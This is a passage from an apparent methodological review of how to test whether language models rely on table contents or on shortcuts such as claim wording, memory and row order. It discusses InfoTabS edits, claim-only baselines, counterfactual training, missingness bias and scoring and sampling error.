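Zhang and colleagues tested whether several shuffled views of a table help a model find errors, and compared this with repeated runs on the original order. With one shuffled view, Qwen Plus named all the faulty rows in 45.5% of cases. With five different shuffled views, it named every faulty row at least once across the five in 78.7% of cases, compared with 58.9% when it inspected the table five times in its original order. Having five attempts therefore probably accounts for some of the 33-point gain between one shuffled view and five. The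 advantage of shuffling over repetition was 20 points for both Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5. For GLM-4.5-Air it was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

The advantage was smaller in the final answers. Qwen Plus answered 64.9% of the questions correctly after five shuffled inspections and 60.7% after five repeated ones. Shuffling turned 39 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain of 13 out of 313 could be due to chance.

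### Building or training models to ignore order

A model can be designed so that row order doesn't affect its answers. *TableFormer* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) does this by giving the model the relations between parts of a table, for example that two cells share a row, instead of row numbers. Such a model passes every reordering test whether or not it uses the contents of the table. Without row numbers, it also can't answer a question about the first row.

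Making an existing language model independent of order is harder. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called PINE, which changes the model's attention and the way it numbers positions. The paper gave a model the same material in eight orders and measured consistency as the largest share of identical answers. A model independent of order would score 100%. With PINE, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 50% and 92% on five collections, lower than without PINE, and its accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points.

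Chu and colleagues also compared ways of training three small models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The material consisted of passages, worked maths problems or example reviews, but no tables. Ordinary fine-tuning used each training example in one order, and augmented fine-tuning used it in eight. A third method used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing good answers. The table gives accuracy and consistency (in %) for Llama-3.2-3B on two collections of questions about passages, SQuAD v2 and SearchQA, and on the maths collection GSM8K.

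| Training | SQuAD v2, accuracy / consistency | SearchQA, accuracy / consistency | GSM8K, accuracy / consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.7 / 89.0 | 58.7 / 81.2 | 22.9 / 56.8 |
| Augmented fine-tuning | 58.1 / 82.6 | 56.3 / 86.5 | 14.4 / 58.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.4 / 89.6 | 62.5 / 84.7 | 23.2 / 58.5 |

Across the three models and five collections, augmented fine-tuning raised consistency in 12 of 15 cases but lowered accuracy in 14. A model can become more consistent by giving the same wrong answer for every row order, and the share of such answers rose in all 15 cases. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in every case and consistency in 14, though most of the gains were below 2 points.

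Chu and colleagues designed their reinforcement learning to reward consistency and accuracy separately. Let R be the reward for one answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong), G the average reward over the eight orders of the same question, and B the average over all the questions in the batch. Each answer then counts as

α(G − B) + (1 − α)(R − G)

The first part is meant to reward the model for questions it gets right in many orders, and the second for individual right answers. But the researchers set α to 0.5, which cancels G and leaves (R − B)/2. The method then rewards only right answers, whatever the order of the material, so the gain in consistency must be a by-product of being right in more of the orders.

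There is less evidence from tables. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on edited examples, but this did not fix the weaknesses they had found, and it lowered the model's overall performance. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three systems on tables with rows and columns swapped, a much larger change than a new row order. OmniTab lost 58 points on such tables before this training and still lost 42 after it.

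## When a failed test is evidence of a shortcut

Gupta and colleagues conclude from their tests that RoBERTa-large bases its predictions on patterns in the claims and on memorised facts, not on the table. Suppose a model still labels the release claim contradicted after someone changes the release date of *Breakfast in America* from March to December 1979. Getting from this failure to a shortcut takes five steps:

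1. A correct reader would respond to the edit.
2. The model did not respond.
3. So its output did not depend on the content that the edit changed.
4. So its output depended on something else.
5. That something else is a shortcut, a cue other than the relevant table content that leads to right answers on the usual test set.

### Which steps need further evidence

An experimenter can give the edited tables to people to check whether a correct reader would respond to the edits. Jain and colleagues used their editing tool to make 982 pairs of an edited InfoTabS table and a claim. People labelled about 85% of them correctly, as they did with the original pairs, while RoBERTa-large did worse on the edited ones. So people can generally follow such edits, but they mislabelled about 15% of the pairs, and a model may fail a single item just because its claim is ambiguous. The experimenter can observe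 directly whether the model responded, but needs more than one run if its answers vary between runs.

If the answer stays the same, we know only that this edit to this table made no difference. As the deletion tests showed, the model did not necessarily ignore the row. Here it may have read "December" correctly and then misjudged whether December is the end of the year.

A model can also fail the test without having found a different cue. When it can't work out which label fits a claim, it may give the label it gives most often. If the three labels are equally common in the usual test set, this does no better there than random guessing, so it isn't a shortcut.

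Calling the cue a shortcut requires the most evidence. The experimenter has to show that the cue predicts the right answer in ordinary data, and that the model being tested changes its answers when the cue changes. A claim-only model provides evidence only that the cue predicts the answer.

### Models that could use a shortcut but mostly don't

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares such a model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. The student could use them to pass, but may still learn to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa-large, on the sentence pairs of SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only one.

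They then selected pairs that the claim-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the other sentence so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the wording of the claims would have got most of these wrong, but RoBERTa-base got about 73% right. Its accuracy was only 42% when the correct label changed from neutral to entailed, but averaged 83% when the label switched between entailed and contradicted.

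On InfoTabS, the corresponding figure for RoBERTa-large was 44%. One plausible reason for the difference is dataset size. SNLI has 570,000 pairs and InfoTabS about 24,000, so training on SNLI exposes a model to many more claims whose wording points to the wrong label. Rewriting a sentence also tends to change more words than editing a date in a table.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tested more models and datasets. The researchers replaced one part of the input with the same part of another example chosen at random, much like pairing the release claim with the table for *Bridesmaids*. The correct label should then be neutral, so they measured how often a model no longer gave its original label of entailed or contradicted.

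On MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, 12 fine-tuned models changed between 47% and 82% of these labels. On SQuAD 2.0, which has questions about passages, they changed at least 97% of their answers. Yet the best model given only part of the input scored 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, the highest of any dataset tested, and 62% on MNLI. A strong claim-only score is therefore a poor guide to whether the full model uses the wording.

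Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test by checking whether the two parts share many words, since a random pair seldom does. The table tests edit single rows and values, so they are harder to pass this way.

### Telling the shortcuts apart

Each possible shortcut predicts a different pattern of mistakes, so an experimenter can choose an edit that separates it from the others.

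| Possible shortcut | Test | Result if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the claim | Change a detail of the claim so that its label reverses, and leave the table alone | The old label |
| Memory | Edit facts that the model can give without the table, and facts that it can't | Many more failures on the facts it knows |
| Row position | Reverse the rows of a sorted table | The entry now in the old position, such as the last row |
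| Common answers | Remove the relevant cells for questions with many different answers | The same answer again and again, such as "2019" |

Editing the claim and leaving the table alone distinguishes a model that relies on memory from one that relies on the claim's wording. If a claim about an album's length is changed from 46 minutes to 56, both the table and the real album contradict it. A model that remembers the album will then give the correct new label, while one that relies on the sentence pattern will give the old one. If the experimenter changes the length in the table instead, both models will tend to give the old label.

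### Editing the claims

Gupta and colleagues ran this kind of test on RoBERTa-large by changing names, descriptive phrases, negations, numbers, dates and words like "most" in claims that the table entails or contradicts. For example, adding "not" to the release claim makes it true, while changing 1979 to 1989 leaves it false.

A program made the label-preserving edits, using the fact that a false claim such as "over 3 hours" stays false if the number goes up. To reverse a label, the researchers usually doubled or halved a number and corrected the cases where this failed. An expert made all the edits that turned false claims into true ones.

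The next table gives the accuracy (in %) of the full model and the claim-only model. Neither had any training on edited claims.

| Model and data | Original claims | Label preserved | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard test set | 68.94 | 69.56 | 51.48 |
| Claim-only model, standard test set | 63.52 | 60.27 | 31.02 |
| Full model, training set | 99.44 | 92.98 | 53.92 |
| Claim-only model, training set | 96.39 | 70.23 | 19.23 |

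On the standard test set, the full model lost 17 points when the edits reversed the label and none when they left it unchanged, so the edits didn't confuse the model in general. Memory of the real facts can't explain the loss either, since it would have led the model to the new label. This is the best direct evidence that the model relies on wording.

Gupta and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model ignores the information in the claims. A model that always repeated its original label would have scored at most 31% on the flipped claims, because it would be right only on those it originally got wrong. The full model scored 20 points higher than that. If the columns cover much the same claims, it stayed right after the edit on at least 30% of the claims it originally got right.

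The claim-only scores also show that the table matters more than results on the original claims suggest. The full model beats the claim-only model by 5 points on the original claims and by 20 points on the flipped ones. The wording and the table usually support the same label, so having the table adds little until an edit makes them support different labels.

Some of the 17 points may come from poor reasoning. A model that finds "46:06" in the table but can't reliably compare it with "56 minutes" will also make mistakes, and probably more when the wording favours the wrong label. Poor reasoning and reliance on wording are hard to separate here, because a cue helps a model most when it can't do the calculation.

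The claim-only model lost nearly the same amount whether labels were reversed by editing the claim (32.5 points) or by hand-editing the table (33.2 points), so the wording was about equally misleading in both tests. But the full model lost 17.5 points with edited claims and 28.0 with edited tables. The extra 10.5 points are consistent with reliance on memory, which would hurt the model only when the tables were edited. They could also come from mistakes in the new labels or from differences between the two sets of claims.

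### Datasets with fewer wording cues

A finding about wording in InfoTabS may not carry over to TabFact, where Wang's classifier scored only 51.7% using surface features. Leaving out either the word-overlap features or the cue words made little difference to its score. If a model keeps its answer after a relevant row is deleted from a TabFact table, there is less reason to suspect that it relied on word overlap or cue words.

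The result doesn't rule out wording cues in TabFact. DeBERTa, a language model that Wang trained on the same 10,000 examples, reached only 57.4%, while *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% for GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt. DeBERTa had therefore barely learned the task, and both of Wang's models would have missed a pattern that takes more than 10,000 examples to learn.

### Fine-tuning on a few edited examples

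A model may fail because its training data let it get by with a shortcut, or because it can't do what the edited examples require. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to tell these apart. They continue training the model on a small number of the difficult examples, then test it on both the original and the difficult test sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

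- The model improves on the difficult examples and stays good on the original ones. The original training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes. The model probably can't handle this kind of example.
- The model gets worse on the original examples, whether or not it improves on the difficult ones. The two sets may differ in how common each label is, or in which cues predict it.

Liu and colleagues found that one model needed only 100 examples to learn to ignore an irrelevant phrase containing "not", whereas training on misspelled sentences barely helped. With number problems, 100 examples closed the gap between the model's scores on the original and difficult tests, but lowered its score on the original. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Three simple rules solved over 80% of the number problems. For example, 35% of the claims contained "more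 than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labelled neutral. So a model can also pass a difficult test by learning a new shortcut.

Gupta and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-large, using 100 to 300 edited claims or the same number of pairs with edited tables. The table below gives accuracy (in %) on the standard test set and its edited versions. The neutral column is an estimate that assumes a third of the test claims are neutral and the claims chosen for editing are typical of the other two-thirds.

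| Training examples | Whole test set | Entailed and contradicted claims | Neutral claims (estimate) | Label preserved | Label flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited claims: none | 74.88 | 68.94 | 87 | 69.56 | 51.48 |
| Edited claims: 100 | 67.44 | 68.05 | 66 | 65.67 | 57.91 |
| Edited claims: 300 | 67.24 | 68.36 | 65 | 66.29 | 57.49 |
| Edited tables: none | 74.88 | 71.99 | 81 | 69.65 | 44.01 |
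| Edited tables: 100 | 69.72 | 66.05 | 77 | 75.03 | 50.40 |
| Edited tables: 300 | 67.34 | 65.59 | 71 | 74.23 | 52.09 |

The model got better at the flipped examples and worse on the standard test set. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it uses cues in the original data that fail on the edited data, and vice versa. They take this as further evidence that the model relies too much on such cues.

A simpler explanation for the edited claims is that the extra training may have taught the model to stop using the neutral label, because none of the edited examples are neutral. Liu and colleagues warn that their method isn't very informative when most of the examples have the same label, and a set with one label missing causes a similar problem. The estimates fit this explanation well, since accuracy on entailed and contradicted claims hardly changed while accuracy on neutral claims fell by about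 20 points. The estimates are rough, as the two starting estimates for neutral claims differ by 6 points when they should be equal, but an error of that size can't explain a 20-point fall. However, if the model used the neutral label less often, its accuracy on the other claims should also have improved, and it did not.

Conflicting cues are a more plausible explanation for the results on the edited tables, which missing neutral examples can't explain. Accuracy on entailed and contradicted claims fell by about 6 points with the true tables but rose by 5 points when the edits preserved the label. The model ended up 9 points more accurate on false tables than on true ones, so it probably learned something specific to the edited pairs.

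### Larger and more varied training sets

A later study of the same task shows that the fall in standard accuracy isn't inevitable. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) edited InfoTabS claims in five ways: introducing typos, adding negations, changing numbers, changing places, or paraphrasing. They then continued training RoBERTa-large on 500 examples of one kind of edit or on a mixture. These are some of the resulting accuracies (in %).

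| Further training on | Standard test set | Negations | Numbers | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.72 | 46.90 | 67.20 | 70.20 |
| 500 typos | 75.28 | 43.70 | 64.30 | 66.00 |
| 500 paraphrases | 73.56 | 40.80 | 70.30 | 67.80 |
| 500 negations | 66.94 | 71.90 | 69.60 | 69.70 |
| 500 numbers | 62.06 | 49.60 | 85.40 | 83.00 |
| 500 places | 55.78 | 53.90 | 84.60 | 86.10 |
| 100 of each kind | 70.40 | 58.48 | 78.78 | 78.50 |
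| 500 of each kind | 72.62 | 66.06 | 82.02 | 80.52 |

Training on numbers alone lowered standard accuracy by 11 points, and training on places alone lowered it by 17. A mixture of the same total size, with 100 examples of each kind, lowered it by about 2. Since the number of examples was the same, the difference must come from the kinds of examples used. With 500 of each kind, the model kept its standard accuracy and was still much better on three of the five kinds of edit, though not on typos or paraphrases.

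Label balance may again be part of the reason. Typos and paraphrases don't change a claim's label, so those sets can include neutral claims, and training on them didn't lower standard accuracy. In the paper's examples, changing a number or a place turns an entailed claim into a contradicted one. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues don't report how common each label was in the training sets, so this is a guess.

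The fall to 67% in the earlier study is weak evidence that RoBERTa-large depends on shortcuts, because a narrow training set alone can cause a fall that large. The model's success after training on the mixture doesn't show that it learned to use tables, either. All the edits were to the claims, and the edited claims may contain patterns of their own. Training a claim-only model on the same mixture would show how well the edited claims' labels can be predicted from their wording alone.

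### Training on counterfactual tables

If a model relies on a claim's wording because the wording usually predicts the label, training it on more examples where the same claim is true of one table and false of another should help. Several groups have built such data.

*Realistic Data Augmentation Framework for Enhancing Tabular Reasoning* (2022) creates counterfactual tables by replacing values at random, under rules that keep each table consistent. For example, the edited table for the actress Janet Leigh combines her date of birth with another person's date of death, which must be later. The paper argues that this prevents a model from relying on facts it has already learned. Wang and Liu describe a similar system called Tenet, which modifies tables and uses database queries to generate claims about them for training.

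Altering the claims takes less work, but the labels may then be wrong. *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training* (2020) took 4.1 million sentences from Wikipedia pages with tables and changed each one slightly to make a false version. In a manual check of 100 examples, the table refuted 82% of the altered sentences when a certain kind of supporting mention was present, and 22% otherwise. Adding the examples without such a mention still improved accuracy on the final tasks. Accuracy can therefore improve even when the table often doesn't support the label, so a gain doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to consult the table.

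The clearest success is with text. Elazar and colleagues added sentence pairs with one randomly replaced sentence to the MNLI training data and labelled them neutral. Google's language model T5-large then changed its label in 99.7% of the tests, up from 71.5%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. However, the same procedure produced the test pairs and the new training pairs. The model may have learned only to answer "neutral" when two sentences have nothing in common, which would help little when a single date changes in a table.

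Training data can teach a model the form of an answer without the substance, as it did in *RSAT*. The 1,000 training examples contained reasoning with cell references, and a program checked that each reference was valid but not that the cell supported the reasoning. The trained models cited real cells that often had little to do with what they wrote. Counterfactual training data needs a similar check that only the table determines the label.

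Pan and colleagues use counterfactuals without training. Their method, CRAFT, turns a question into a statement, writes a second statement that reverses it, has the model look in the table for evidence about both, and weighs the results. With GPT-5-mini, it answers 87.8% of WikiTableQuestions correctly, compared with 86.7% for the best earlier method. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gain is larger, from 70.1% to 81.4%. But the researchers didn't edit the tables, so we can't tell whether the answers depend more on the table or are only better reasoned.

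### When background knowledge is legitimate

One objection to the whole argument is that readers often need knowledge from outside the table, so using it shouldn't count as a shortcut. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues give the example of a table about the comic series *Case Closed*, which lists its run as "May 9, 2018 - present". The claim that the series has run for over five years is labelled "entailed". The label is correct only for a reader who knows that the current date is after May 2023.

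The labels can depend on general knowledge, such as the order of the months, but not on separate knowledge about the album. An edit that reverses the label is a fair test, because a reader applies the same knowledge of the months to the new date and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Deleting a row is more open to the objection. If the Released row is missing and a model still rejects the release claim because it remembers the real date, its answer is factually correct but breaks the rules of the task. A model fine-tuned on InfoTabS has had a chance to learn those rules, since its training examples label claims like the track claim neutral even when the fact is easy to look up. A prompted model gets these rules only from its prompt. Wang and Liu instruct their models to use only the tables. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues instruct theirs not to use outside facts unless they are generally known,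 which leaves the model to decide which facts qualify. Without any such instruction, an answer from memory may be what a user wants.

### Wording shortcuts in prompted models

Another objection is that a model that is only prompted may lack the wording patterns that RoBERTa-large learned in fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues provide some support for this. On MNLI, GPT-3 changed its label in 92.9% of the tests when the prompt contained no examples. This fell to 66.0% with one example of each label and 62.0% with three, although its ordinary accuracy went up.

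GPT-3 seems unlikely to learn patterns of phrasing from only a few examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that it may have seen MNLI in training and memorised the labels. The examples might then help it recognise the dataset. They might also make it more willing to choose a label other than neutral for two unrelated sentences. The effect does not occur in every model. Flan-T5-XL, which was trained to follow instructions on many tasks, stayed at about 99% with or without examples.

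On InfoTabS, prompted models lose accuracy when the claims change. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 labelled 69.5% of the original claims correctly and 57.6% of the edited ones, averaged over the five kinds of edit. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 53.3%. But GPT-3.5's biggest loss, 17 points, came from typos, and its smallest, 6 points, from changed numbers. A model that judged claims by their sentence pattern should have lost the most accuracy on changed numbers, at least where the change reversed the label. The losses look more like general difficulty with altered text than like the wording shortcut in RoBERTa-large.

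More recent evidence is indirect and mixed. The high claim-only scores in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* suggest that GPT-4 links certain words with certain labels when it writes claims, but it may not use those links when it judges someone else's claim.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* examined the internals of 16 language models and found that the early layers process the whole table, the middle layers pick out the cells relevant to the question, and the late layers strengthen that content for the answer. These models are therefore unlikely to ignore the table, but a model can locate the Released row and still base its answer on the claim's phrasing when the case is close.

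An experimenter could test this by giving a current model the hand-edited InfoTabS tables, with no examples in the prompt, and comparing its errors with those of the claim-only model. RoBERTa-large failed more often where the claim's wording favoured the original label. If the prompted model failed about equally often whether or not the wording favoured that label, its errors would have to come from something other than the wording cues that the claim-only model learned.

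## How the construction of the edited tables affects the result

A model's score on edited tables depends on the test as well as the model. A wrong reference label, a wrongly marked row or a strict scoring rule can cause a model that reads the table correctly to fail, and other choices in building the test can let a model that reads it poorly pass.

### Whether the edited item has the assumed answer

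Gupta and colleagues edited InfoTabS tables by hand, and the annotators who checked the edited tables agreed with 88.45% of the labels on the training set and 86.57% on the standard test set. If every disagreement reflects a wrong label that nobody corrected, a model that reads every table correctly can score at most 86.57% on the flipped test pairs. The loss of about 13 points would come from the wrong labels but would look like an effect of the edits.

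Wrong labels affect a weaker model differently, because its wrong answers sometimes match them. Let e be the share of wrong labels and a the model's true accuracy. Suppose that each wrong label is the opposite of the right one, and that the model is as accurate on these pairs as on the others. Then

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

| True accuracy (%) | Score with 13.43% wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 |
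| 90 | 79.3 |
| 70 | 64.6 |
| 50 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 35.4 |

RoBERTa-large scored 44.01%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of about 42%, so wrong labels can't explain its poor result. They matter much more for a better model. A model that scores 80% on these pairs would have a true accuracy of about 91%, and wrong labels would cause more than half of its apparent errors.

Some of the disagreements must be mistakes by the annotator who checked the labels, so the real limit is probably higher than 86.57%. Testing people on both versions of the tables avoids having to guess this limit. On the pairs that Jain and Rai collected with TabPert, people did about as well after the edits as before, but RoBERTa-large fell from 78.91% to 61.26%. Since people disagreed with the labels about equally often before and after the edits, the causes of that disagreement can't explain a fall of nearly 18 points.

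The answers in FREB-TQA seem more reliable. Two people checked 200 of the edited questions, and their answers matched 92.5% and 93.5% of the reference answers. Many of the mismatches were only missing minus signs, so the share of wrong reference answers is probably well below 7%.

Automatic edits are riskier because they can make the reference answer wrong. One edit that Wang tested replaces a value mentioned in the question with another from the same column. If "Olsson" becomes "Leslie" in the vote table, the question of how many votes Olsson received no longer has an answer, but the reference answer is still 4. After such swaps, TAPEX's F1 score on WikiTableQuestions fell from 0.507 to 0.349. Much of that fall may reflect wrong reference answers, because people had judged that these swaps rarely preserved the answer. Wang therefore treats the swaps as a stress test and doesn't assume that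 the old answer is still right.

### Editing tables by hand with TabPert

A program can also create an impossible table. If it moves the release of *Breakfast in America* to 1977, the album comes out before the band has recorded it. Jain and Rai point out that there are too many such constraints to program them all. In TabPert, a program therefore drafts each table by shuffling values between tables, and a person corrects the draft.

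The person drags values from one table to another in a web browser. If TabPert knows the types of the rows, it blocks moves between rows of different types, such as putting a person's name into a date of birth row. The person can also add or delete rows and rewrite the claim. For every value, the tool records whether it came from another table, another kind of row or the training set, and whether someone changed it by hand. An experimenter can use these records to see which kinds of edit cause the most errors.

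Jain and Rai tried the tool on 47 InfoTabS tables with 423 claims. They asked annotators for three edited versions of each table: one that reverses the labels by changing only the table, one that reverses them by changing the claims, and one with new claims that need similar reasoning. RoBERTa-large lost more accuracy when annotators reversed the labels through the table than through the claims, as it did in the tests by Gupta and colleagues.

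### How the experimenter finds the relevant rows

A deletion test depends on correctly identifying the relevant rows. For InfoTabS, five workers marked the rows they considered relevant, and the majority decided. Agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.78, and at least three of the five marked the same relevant rows in 82.4% of cases.

It takes less work to have a program search the table for the reference answer and mark every row that contains it. Wang checked this method on 5,067 simple questions from WikiTableQuestions that come with a database query, since running the query shows which rows it selects. The search had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.71. A looser version, which also looked for words from the question, raised recall to 0.81 but lowered precision to 0.39. A search for "4" can find a 4 in the wrong column. If the question is who received the fewest votes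 and the answer is "Olsson", the search misses Leslie's row, which a reader needs for the comparison.

A language model can also mark the relevant cells. For WikiTableQuestions, Zhou and colleagues used such marks from earlier work. If the marking model resembles the one being tested, both may miss the same cells, and the test won't reveal the problem.

The table below shows how often wrong marks would make a perfect reader seem to fail a deletion test on 100 hypothetical tables. Each table has nine rows, exactly one of which is necessary for the answer. The experimenter deletes each marked row and expects the answer to change, then deletes each unmarked row and expects the answer to stay the same. The figures for marks made by people assume a precision and recall of 0.90, close to the level of agreement among the InfoTabS workers.

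| How the rows were found | Marked rows | Irrelevant rows among them | Apparent failures, marked rows (%) | Apparent failures, unmarked rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Search for the answer | 115 | 44 | 38 | 3.7 |
| Looser search | 208 | 127 | 61 | 2.7 |

Wrong marks distort the test on marked rows far more than the test on unmarked rows, because few rows are marked and many irrelevant rows could be marked by mistake. Low precision is therefore a bigger problem than low recall.

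For RoBERTa-large, errors in which rows people marked as relevant make little difference to the result. When a row marked as relevant was deleted, the model failed to change its answer from entailed to neutral 75.8% of the time. On rows marked by mistake, it would have failed about 94% of the time, since it seldom changed to neutral after losing an irrelevant row. If a tenth of the marks were mistakes, its failure rate on truly relevant rows was about 74%. If the rows had instead been found by searching for the answer, the model would have appeared to fail about 81% of the time, and a perfect reader 38%.

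### Whether the edited table looks unnatural to the model

A model may also change its answer because the edited input is unlike anything in its training data. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises this objection to tests that remove parts of an image.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs with small squares blacked out. The classifier began to answer "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", and its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important parts first. It was evidently reacting to the pattern of black squares, a distortion they call missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, also measured this bias in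 a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by replacing words in medical questions with a placeholder.

One response is to retrain the model after the removal, so that incomplete inputs are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes this method and calls it remove-and-retrain. In a table test, however, a model retrained without the relevant rows would learn to judge the claims from their wording as well as it could. Its score would show how well the remaining data predicts the answers, but not whether the original model used the rows. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the method also has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map of the important features is. Sridhar and colleagues note that outsiders can't retrain a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

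Deleting a row is a fairly mild edit by comparison. The distortion largely disappeared when Jain, Salman and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and dropped the patches instead of blacking them out. Retraining that model made little difference. Deleting a row from a table's text is more like dropping a patch than blacking it out. Infoboxes also differ in which rows they have, so one without a Length row looks ordinary. A table with a single cell containing "None", which Zhou and colleagues used in one of their tests, is much stranger.

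Unfamiliar input also explains some failures better than others. It can explain why a model changes an answer that should stay the same. But RoBERTa-large mostly failed by keeping its label after losing a relevant row, and it is hard to see why an odd-looking table would make that more likely. Missingness bias, however, can pull answers towards a particular class, as when a tumour classifier tested by Sridhar and colleagues drifted towards "healthy". If RoBERTa-large drifted towards "contradicted" on incomplete tables, it would keep its contradicted labels for the wrong reason.

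Deleting irrelevant rows, ideally of similar length to the relevant ones, is a good control for both problems because it leaves the tables looking just as incomplete as deleting relevant rows does. In the deletion tests, removing irrelevant rows had little effect on RoBERTa-large.

Removing more rows may have a larger effect. When Jain and Rai gave RoBERTa-large only the relevant rows, its accuracy on the original pairs fell from 78.91% to 74.11%, although these rows should have contained all the necessary evidence. The fall amounts to only about 20 of the 423 pairs. In the earlier study by Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, a system built to work from selected rows did better with them than with the whole table, so the fall may have come from the unfamiliar format. On the edited pairs, the same removal raised accuracy from 61.26% to 65.85%.

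The experimenter can replace a row instead of deleting it. If "Language: English" replaces the Length row, the length claim becomes neutral, as it would after a deletion, but the table keeps its number of rows and the other rows stay where they were. If the model gives the same label after both edits, the shorter table probably isn't the cause of that label. The replacement has to be plausible, though. Sridhar and colleagues found that replacement methods worked inconsistently, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends some replacements over others.

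Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, which leaves the model alone and corrects its output. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the possible labels, the corrected scores are

Wz + b

The correction's parameters, W and b, are fitted so that the corrected prediction for an incomplete input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. With three labels, there are only 12 numbers to fit. In a table test, this correction could remove the effect the experimenter wants to measure, because deleting a relevant row should change the prediction. Fitting it only on deletions of irrelevant rows would be safer. The method also needs the model's raw scores, which companies don't always provide.

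### Answer options and instructions

Some prompts ask a question-answering model for only the answer, as FREB-TQA did with GPT-3.5. If the information needed to answer has been removed from the table, even a careful model must then either guess or disobey the prompt by declining to answer.

Adding the option "cannot be determined" solves this but lets a model pass the deletion test by declining too often. The experimenter should therefore offer the same option when the answer is still in the table and count refusals in those cases as errors. Suppose one model declines after 90% of relevant deletions and 60% of irrelevant ones, while another declines after 70% and 5%. The first model detects more of the relevant deletions, but the second is much better at telling them from irrelevant ones.

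Instructions about outside knowledge also change what a test measures. Wang and Liu tell their models to use only the tables, so their counterfactual gaps measure how well a model follows the table when told to. The gaps would probably be larger without that instruction, and running the test with and without it would show by how much.

Dutta and colleagues found that models tend to treat tables as well formed. Adding a warning about distortions to the prompt improved their answers, but the recovery was incomplete and inconsistent. Such a warning also makes the test less like ordinary use, where nobody tells the model that something is wrong.

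An instruction doesn't help if the model can't follow it. Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, answered 5.14% of Wang and Liu's questions correctly on the original database and 0.93% on the edited one. The version trained to follow instructions answered 68.22% and 43.46% correctly. The first model's scores on the two databases differ by only about 4 points because it could barely do the task.

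### Scoring the answers

Strict string matching can reject most correct answers. Wang ran the WikiTableQuestions reference queries, which should return the right answers by design, and compared the results with the reference answers. Only 37.9% of the queries that ran returned a string identical to the reference answer. Under a looser rule that ignored capitalization and punctuation, accepted partial matches and allowed small numerical differences, 89.8% matched.

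A looser rule can cause a different problem when the experimenter has changed a value. The tolerance must always be smaller than the edit, or the rule will accept the old value as correct. Wang's rule accepts numbers that differ by up to 1%. If an edit changes an album's release year from 1979 to 1989, a difference of only about 0.5%, the rule would still accept 1979.

A language model that acts as the judge needs checking too. Wang and Liu inspected GPT-4o's judgments by hand and revised its instructions several times, for example to handle answers in unusual formats, but they don't report how often the final version agreed with people. Wang reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 15 of the 20 automatic error-type labels it checked. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

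A judge's mistakes do the most harm if they are more common for one version of the tables. GPT-4o has probably learned many of the same real-world facts as the models it judges, so it might be more lenient towards an answer that is true in reality but false in the edited database, which would make the counterfactual gap look too small. The experimenter can check for this by having people score a sample of answers from each version without knowing which version each answer came from.

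### Uncertainty in small samples

Published margins can be too narrow. For RoBERTa-large's 44.01% on the flipped test pairs, Gupta and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.72 points. They calculated it from 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the pairs, and samples that large overlap heavily. The usual standard error for 942 pairs is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 942) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points, more than twice as much. Training adds further variation. When the researchers trained five versions of the model on different parts of the training data, the scores on the standard test set had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

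ContraTable's gaps for single levels are less certain than its overall gaps because each rests on fewer questions. On the 74 hardest questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite gave four fewer right answers with the edited tables. Even if only four answers changed, all from right to wrong, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 12.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-Mini gave 14 fewer right answers on the same questions. The corresponding probability is about 0.01% if only 14 answers changed, but about 6% if all 17 of its original errors became right and 31 right answers became wrong. Publishing how many answers changed in each direction would remove this uncertainty.

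Several questions about the same table also provide less evidence than the same number about different tables, since one badly made edit can affect every question about that table. Jain and Rai collected 982 edited pairs from only 109 tables.

### A minimal design for one table and one question

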